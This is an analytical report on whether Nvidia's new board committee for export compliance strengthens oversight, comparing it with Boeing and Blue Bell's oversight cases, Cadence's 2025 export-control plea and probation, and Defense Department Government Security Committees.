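Export compliance is probably central enough to Nvidia's business to count as mission critical. Nvidia sells more than one kind of product, but most of its revenue comes from data-centre products, and its most advanced chips are subject to export controls. The government can close a market to Nvidia at short notice, or bar a company from exporting at all after a serious violation. The directors could argue that most of their sales go to lawful customers in America and friendly countries, but that is harder to argue now that the board's chair has called the national security challenges of these chips unprecedented.

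The plaintiffs will have more trouble proving the first kind of breach, because Nvidia's governance committee already covered trade compliance. The committee met only three times a year, which was little supervision for a risk of this size, but it did provide some.

| | Blue Bell before the 2015 recall | Boeing before March 2019 | Nvidia before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central risk | Food safety | Aircraft safety | Export compliance (probably) |
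| Board committee responsible for it | None | None | Governance committee |
| Warning | Positive listeria tests | Lion Air crash | Press reports and investigations of Megaspeed |
| Did the directors know of the warning? | Not according to the minutes | Yes | Not known |
| Crime by the company | Guilty plea in 2020 | Admitted fraud in a 2021 agreement | No charge |

The second kind of breach is the more serious danger. The New York Times reported on Megaspeed in October 2025, and in May 2026 the short seller Culper Research alleged "uncomfortably close ties" between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang. The directors had reason to be sceptical, because a short seller profits when a share price falls, but they could have asked Jensen Huang whether the allegation was true. By his account, they did not ask until recently. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang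 could open the door*, ask who conducted the review that cleared Megaspeed, and whether it went to independent directors or only to management.

Sonnenfeld and Tian go further than the law in saying that a board must do its own monitoring even where the risk was unforeseeable. Directors can't consciously ignore something they couldn't foresee. If Huang hid the relationship from the other directors, that is a good argument against him and a fairly good one in their favour.

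A 2022 decision gives Nvidia's directors another defence. The court dismissed oversight claims against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had broken into. The Weinberg Center's *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2022) explains that such claims usually require the company to have broken the law, because outsiders can cause other kinds of harm however well the directors do their job. Smugglers who deceive a reseller are outsiders in this sense. Until November 2026 the law generally allowed a cloud company to rent Nvidia's chips to Chinese users, so the directors weren't tolerating a crime if they let that continue.

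The suits' oversight claims would be much stronger if the government charged Nvidia over Megaspeed and the minutes showed that the directors had known about the investigation since 2024. Without both, those claims will probably fail.

### What a new committee adds to the defence

With this committee in place, it will be very hard to claim that Nvidia's board has no system for overseeing exports. The directors will also have better records. Shareholders can demand board minutes before they sue, and Weil Gotshal took the Boeing case as a reminder to document safety oversight in a form that a company can hand over (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021)). If Suzanne Nora Johnson's committee questions a sale to Thailand in March and the minutes record the answer, those minutes may end a lawsuit two years later.

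The committee also makes it harder for its members to say they didn't know about a problem. Suppose the compliance team tells them that a large customer has refused an inspection, and they do nothing. Before November, the warning might have gone no further than Huang, but now three named directors would have received it. In a 2019 case about the drug company Clovis Oncology, the board had committees and received regular reports on a crucial drug trial. The court let the claims against the directors proceed because they had allegedly ignored warnings in those reports.

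A committee formed in November 2026 can't help defend the directors' conduct in earlier years, because a court judges directors by what they did at the time. Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee was two years old when Zurn ruled, and it didn't change her view of the directors' conduct in 2018. American courts also generally don't accept a later improvement as proof of earlier fault, because doing so would discourage companies from making improvements. Schnipper therefore can't simply cite the new committee as proof that the directors were at fault before it existed.

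Directors can also satisfy the law without preventing much misconduct. Arlen, a law professor at New York University, argues that the traditional standard let them avoid liability while running a system that made crime easier and more profitable. She wants directors to have more precise duties to get information about violations the company has detected and to oversee the investigation of those violations. By that measure, Nvidia's committee should ask to see the file on Megaspeed, whether or not a judge would require it.

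### How common such committees are

Boeing is a single case, and it is well known largely because things went wrong there twice. If a board's safety committee prevented an accident, no investigators and very few journalists would look into it. Researchers therefore need to study many committees to learn what they usually do.

Armour, Garrett, Jeffrey Gordon and Geeyoung Min collected data on 6,372 American listed companies from 2004 to 2017. They counted any board committee with "compliance" in its name as a compliance committee, including audit committees that had merely added the word. Even so, only 4.85% of companies had one by 2017. The accounting firm PwC had reported a figure of 20% a year earlier, but it had surveyed mainly compliance professionals, who tend to work for companies that take compliance seriously.

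Companies that the Justice Department had taken action against in the previous three years were much more likely to have a compliance committee. Prosecutors seldom demanded one, and only five of the 329 settlements and plea agreements that the researchers could read required it. More often, prosecutors demanded a bigger compliance programme, and the board then created a committee to supervise it. A high rate of prosecution elsewhere in the same industry made no clear difference. Aircraft makers had the highest rate of prosecution of any industry, at three companies out of 24, but none of the 24 had a compliance committee. About 1.4% of the 367 makers of electronic equipment, the category that includes chips, had one.

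The researchers suspect that boards avoid these committees partly because investors may see one as a sign of trouble. That would help explain Nvidia's timing, since its problem was already widely known by 17 November 2026 and forming a committee could no longer reveal it.

A company was also more likely to have a committee if one of its directors sat on the board of another company that had one. Nora Johnson's experience on Pfizer's compliance committee may therefore have influenced the Nvidia board's decision, though the scandal is the more likely cause.

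Armour and colleagues also describe three companies. LendingClub, an online lender, pushed out its founder in 2016 over faulty loan sales and formed a committee to investigate, but never created a permanent one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, partly because it had reported the misconduct promptly. The insurer AIG created a compliance committee while under investigation, and the committee's chair helped negotiate with New York's attorney general. A 2013 settlement required the casino company Las Vegas Sands to create a compliance committee, and the company got credit for it when settling another case in 2017. These cases suggest that a board's response to a scandal can help its company with the authorities, which Nvidia's directors said they wanted, but they don't show that a committee prevents further violations.

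### Whether committees reduce violations

The 2020 study explains which companies create committees but states that its findings can't establish cause and effect. It is hard to tell whether committees work because troubled companies are more likely to create them. Imagine 100 companies, ten of which have serious compliance problems. Five of the ten create a committee, and so do two of the other 90. Five of the seven companies with committees are then troubled, compared with five of the 93 without. A simple comparison would make committees look harmful even if every one of them helped. Better supervision can also uncover more violations, so recorded violations may rise while actual violations fall.

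More recent work is relevant to the question but doesn't answer it. *Internal Governance Mechanisms and Corporate Misconduct* (Eugster, Kowalewski and Spiewanowski, 2022) examined 2,844 American listed companies from 2007 to 2019. Companies with well-functioning audit committees had fewer violations. This is mildly encouraging, because an audit committee also supervises a specialised risk and hears directly from the staff who check it. However, companies with more independent boards had more violations.

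Lehigh University's *Study* describes a review of 135 earlier studies, covering nearly 80,000 companies in more than 20 countries, that instead linked independent boards to less misconduct. The larger review deserves more weight on that point, though it concentrated on deception of investors and similar wrongdoing, which is quite different from server smuggling. Neither tested compliance committees separately. Nobody can yet say, from data on many companies, whether a committee like Nvidia's reduces violations, or by how much.

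## Oversight on terms set by government

Nvidia's directors decided who would sit on the oversight committee and what it would do, but sometimes the US government sets such terms. Cadence Design Systems, a California company that sells software and machines for designing chips, accepted them in 2025 as part of a guilty plea. Foreign-owned companies accept them in exchange for permission to do classified work, and their boards must have a Government Security Committee.

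### Cadence's sales to a military university

Cadence's customer was the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, which China's Central Military Commission supervises. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put the university on the Entity List because it had built supercomputers with American processors. Officials believed China used the machines to simulate nuclear explosions. After the listing, Cadence needed a licence to supply the university, but its Shanghai subsidiary kept selling without one.

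The sales went through an account in the name of Central South CAD Center, or CSCC. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence admitted to at least 56 illegal exports, worth about $45.3 million, to this customer by September 2020. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, the account's street address did not exist but closely resembled one on the university's campus.

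The sales staff almost certainly knew about the listing, because Cadence's export control officer emailed employees about it the same day. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, writing that the subject was "too sensitive". Technicians installed Cadence's machines on the campus, a military site with strict security rules. In 2019 a sales director told a colleague to recall a weekly email about customers and resend it without a reference to the People's Liberation Army.

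Commissions explain some of this. Almost half of one account executive's pay in 2020 may have come from sales to CSCC. But for the three managers above that employee, the share was less than 1.5%, so a board that looked only at bonuses would have found little to worry about.

### How Cadence found out

Until 2019 Cadence had only one export control officer. In mid-2020 BIS tightened its rules on military customers, and Cadence's compliance staff reviewed its Chinese accounts. They could find no public record that CSCC existed. They also found, in records Cadence had held for years, that CSCC's contacts used university email addresses and that the hardware was on the university's campus. Cadence dropped the customer on 10 September 2020.

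Cadence's next actions were arguably worse, because by then its senior people knew there was a problem. In October the head of CSCC complained to a senior Cadence executive about losing the account and described CSCC as "effectively" Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. Other senior executives saw the message. Cadence still agreed to let Phytium take over CSCC's contracts, after checking that Phytium was a separate company and obtaining its written promise not to use the products for military purposes. Cadence transferred software and chip designs to Phytium until February 2021 and stopped dealing with it on 31 March 2021, eight days before BIS put Phytium on the Entity List.

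Cadence also failed to tell the Justice Department about the illegal sales voluntarily and in time. BIS sent the company a subpoena in February 2021, about five months after its compliance staff worked out who the customer was.

A direct line from the compliance staff to the directors, like the one Nvidia now has, would have been little use before 2020 because the compliance staff didn't know about the university. It could have been very useful that autumn, when Cadence had to decide whether to transfer the contracts to Phytium and whether to tell the government what it had found. Executives with revenue to protect were poorly placed to make either decision. The plea agreement doesn't describe the directors taking any part in them.

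### The penalties and the probation

Cadence agreed to pay a criminal fine of $72.5 million and forfeit the $45.3 million, and BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million. Each agency credited Cadence for some of what it paid or owed the other, which reduced the total. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Cadence's accounts, reports that it paid $140.6 million, about three times the value of the illegal exports. The criminal fine was 20%, or about $18 million, below the legal maximum because Cadence had cooperated and improved its compliance programme.

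The plea agreement also provides for three years of probation, during which Cadence must:

- report to the Justice Department every year on its compliance programme;
- promptly report any evidence that it may have committed another export crime;
- have its chief executive or another authorised officer certify at the end that the programme meets the agreed standard. A knowingly false certificate could itself be a crime.

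BIS also required two audits of export compliance. DLA Piper (2025) says they run through 2028 and calls them "third-party internal audits", while Paul, Weiss' *US Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement* says only that they are internal. The difference matters because a company's own auditors depend on the company for their careers. BIS receives the results either way.

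Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, an outsider who works inside a company at its expense and reports to the government. They considered one unnecessary because Cadence had already hired more compliance staff, improved its screening and promised the yearly reports. Radical Compliance's *Cadence Pays $140M on China Exports* also highlighted the absence of a monitor. Relying on a company's own reports is risky. The Justice Department also relied on Boeing's own reports under a 2021 agreement, and later concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement.

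BIS has imposed much harsher terms. In 2018 it made the Chinese telecoms company ZTE replace its entire board and accept compliance coordinators whom BIS chose. But ZTE had already broken an earlier settlement, whereas Cadence had no criminal record.

### What the plea asks of Cadence's board

Cadence's directors had to authorise the guilty plea, and they resolved that it was in the interest of the company and its shareholders. The agreement requires directors and senior managers to give the compliance programme "strong, explicit, and visible support", and directors must take periodic training.

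For a comparison with Nvidia, the most important term is that the executive in charge of compliance must be able to report directly to the board, one of its committees or another independent body such as internal audit, and must have enough autonomy and resources to do the job. Prosecutors didn't require a new board committee, and Armour and colleagues found that they seldom do.

Nvidia has voluntarily gone further on paper than Cadence had to after pleading guilty, at least in how it organised its board. But if prosecutors decide that Cadence has broken its promises, they can prosecute it again and use its own admissions as evidence. Nvidia's board can change its arrangements whenever it likes, and in November it took only a week to revise its plan for who the new compliance officer would report to.

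### When a company needs a Government Security Committee

A company needs a security clearance of its own before it can work on classified contracts. The Defense Department worries that a foreign investor in the company could use its votes or board seats to gain access to classified information. The rules for such cases are in section 117.11 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency applies them for the department.

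How strict the arrangement is depends mainly on how much power the investor has:

| The foreign investor's position | Usual arrangement | Committee required? |
|---|---|---|
| Has no right to a board seat | A board resolution that keeps the investor away from classified matters | No |
| Has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | Security Control Agreement | Yes |
| Controls the company and keeps a voice on its board | Special Security Agreement | Yes |
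| Owns the company but hands nearly all its voting power to approved Americans | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Yes |

BAE Systems, the British arms maker, runs its American business under a Special Security Agreement. Officials also consider the foreign investor's record of spying on American targets and whether a foreign government owns part of it, among other factors listed in Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation*.

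None of this applies to Nvidia, an American company without a controlling foreign owner.

### Who sits on it and what it does

According to *How FOCI Boards Work*, ISI Defense's guide for defence contractors, the committee normally consists of the cleared outside directors, trustees or proxy holders, together with any company officers who are directors and hold clearances. The foreign owner's representatives do not sit on it. Outside directors must be American citizens who live in the United States, must be approved by the Defense Department, and normally can't have had earlier involvement with the company or its owner. If the rule on earlier involvement applied to Nvidia, Stephen Neal and John Dabiri would probably need an exception, because they had been on the board for years before its committee existed.

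Each member also needs a personal security clearance, which involves a government investigation of matters such as debts and foreign contacts.

The committee must make sure that the company protects classified and export-controlled information and obeys export laws. It works through two employees. A facility security officer is its main adviser, and a technology control officer handles access to controlled technology. Management picks the security officer, but the committee's chair must approve the appointment and any replacement. Nvidia could easily copy this protection by giving Suzanne Nora Johnson a similar say over who heads its two compliance teams.

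The company must also have a technology control plan, which sets out how it will stop foreign employees and visitors from seeing things they aren't authorised to see. The U.S. Army's *Technology Control Plan* says the plan has to cover export-controlled as well as classified information. The company needs outside approval for its plan. An archived page of DSS, the Defense Department's security agency at the time, shows that the agency had to approve it.

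If an engineer from a French parent company visited its American subsidiary to discuss a radar, the plan might require a distinctive badge, an escort and a separate meeting room, and let the engineer see only the drawings that an export licence covers. A similar plan could help protect Nvidia's chip designs, but it would not have restricted Alice Huang's access to Jensen Huang's phone and computer in China unless it also covered the devices that executives take abroad.

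The committee's chair sends the Defense Department an annual report on how the company has carried out its agreement. The report must describe every breach, including accidental ones, and what the company did to prevent further breaches. Officials also meet with the committee at least once a year to discuss how well the arrangement is working.

ISI Defense points out that outside directors owe the usual duties to the company and also a regulatory duty to shield it from foreign influence. If the two conflict, the regulatory duty prevails. A director can cite this duty to an owner who complains about lost profits. Nvidia's directors must refuse a sale they know to be illegal, but they have no comparable duty to put national security first when a lawful sale raises security concerns.

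A Government Security Committee is better suited to keeping a foreign owner away from secrets than to finding servers in Malaysia. Its members know who the owner is, and the people they supervise mostly work in the company's buildings. In the smuggling prosecutions, by contrast, the buyers hid their identities and took the goods abroad. A committee on the Defense Department's model would therefore do more about the suspected espionage at Nvidia than about diversion.

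### Nvidia's terms beside the government's

| | Nvidia's oversight committee | Cadence since its plea | Government Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members? | Nvidia's board | No committee required; Cadence chooses its own compliance executive | The company or its owner, with Defense Department approval |
| May they see classified warnings? | Nvidia has not mentioned clearances | The plea does not provide for it | Yes, if officials decide to share them |
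| Who must hear of failures? | The committee; Nvidia has announced no duty to tell the government | The Justice Department, with audit results going to BIS | The Defense Department |
| Who checks from outside? | Experts whom the committee hires | The Justice Department and BIS, with no monitor | The Defense Department |
| What happens if it fails? | Nothing specific to the committee | Prosecution, longer probation or loss of export privileges | The company can lose its clearance and its classified work |

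The biggest difference is probably who hears about failures. If Nvidia's committee finds that a customer in Thailand has moved 500 servers, American export law generally lets the company decide whether to tell BIS. The directors would have a strong reason to do so, because prosecutors treat companies that come forward more leniently. Cadence also had a choice in September 2020, but it must now report evidence of a possible export crime whether or not its directors think that wise.

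Security clearances are of limited help to directors. A cleared director sees a classified warning only if officials choose to share it, and can't repeat it to colleagues who lack clearances. If Nora Johnson learned from classified intelligence that a customer was a front for the Chinese military, she could urge the board to drop the customer but might be unable to explain why.

BIS can get round this by telling a company in an "is informed" letter that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer or destination. BIS doesn't have to disclose the intelligence behind the letter. It sent Cadence one in November 2021, saying that CSCC posed an unacceptable risk of acting for the university, though Cadence had dropped CSCC as a customer more than a year earlier. Paul, Weiss also describes "red flag" letters, in which BIS calls for more checks on a customer. Nvidia's committee could ask to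 see every such letter the company receives, and its members wouldn't need clearances to read them.

The public learns little from any of the three arrangements. Cadence's yearly reports are confidential, and outsiders can't easily judge whether its programme has improved. The advantage of the government's terms is that someone outside the company sees the bad news.

### The case for voluntary oversight

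A board can act much faster than a prosecutor. Cadence admitted its crime ten years after the illegal sales began and nearly four and a half years after BIS sent its subpoena. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in May 2025. If that inquiry took as long as the one into Cadence and ended in a settlement, the government's terms would arrive in late 2029. Cadence began hiring compliance staff and improving its checks in 2020, without waiting for the government's terms, and prosecutors later relied on that work when they decided against a monitor.

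Companies also know their customers and products well. Cadence's employees recognised the university from email addresses and delivery records that no official would have seen without a subpoena. Nvidia knows which server makers have ordered unusual numbers of chips, and its engineers know what a genuine data centre needs. But salespeople often know the most, and at Cadence some of them used that knowledge to hide information from the compliance staff.

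A voluntary committee can also go beyond what the law requires. On 30 November, less than two weeks after Nvidia's board created its committee, the company announced that specialist AI cloud companies based outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are, Stanciuc reported. The government might have needed months to write such a rule. It isn't public whether the committee had anything to do with the decision.

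Putting Nvidia on probation now, like Cadence, would be unfair because prosecutors haven't charged it, and it would be punished on suspicion. This objection is weaker against the Defense Department's approach, which doesn't require foreign-owned contractors to be guilty of anything. They accept a Government Security Committee because they want classified work, and they can refuse it by giving up that work.

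### Whether anyone has proposed such terms for Nvidia

As of early December 2026, nobody in Congress or the administration appears to have publicly proposed an outside monitor, compulsory audits or government-approved directors for Nvidia. Public demands have mostly been for investigations and tighter export rules. On the day Huang resigned, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported both, along with demands for oversight of the Commerce Department.

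Robert Lighthizer, the US trade representative in Trump's first term, wanted Congress to establish what Nvidia knew about the restrictions and whether it had tried to comply. He made the suggestion on Fox Business on 17 November, the day Nvidia announced its committee, according to EconoTimes' *Lighthizer Urges Congress to Probe Nvidia and U.S. Chip Controls* (2026). Such an inquiry could lead to a demand for outside supervision, but it would mainly examine past conduct. Elizabeth Warren's question in June about an independent evaluation was a little closer to a call for oversight on the government's terms, but she did not ask for the government to choose the evaluator.

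Prosecutors could demand terms in a settlement, though they would first need a case against Nvidia. Congress could set them by law. A shareholder lawsuit could also change the board, as the suit against Boeing's directors did, but private plaintiffs would negotiate those terms.

BIS could probably act soonest. Nvidia now needs licences for most buyers in countries like Malaysia and Singapore, and BIS could make those licences conditional on a yearly audit by a firm it approves, much as it already requires laboratory tests of H200s bound for China. It wouldn't have to show that Nvidia had done anything wrong, but it would need enough staff to read the audits and follow up on them.
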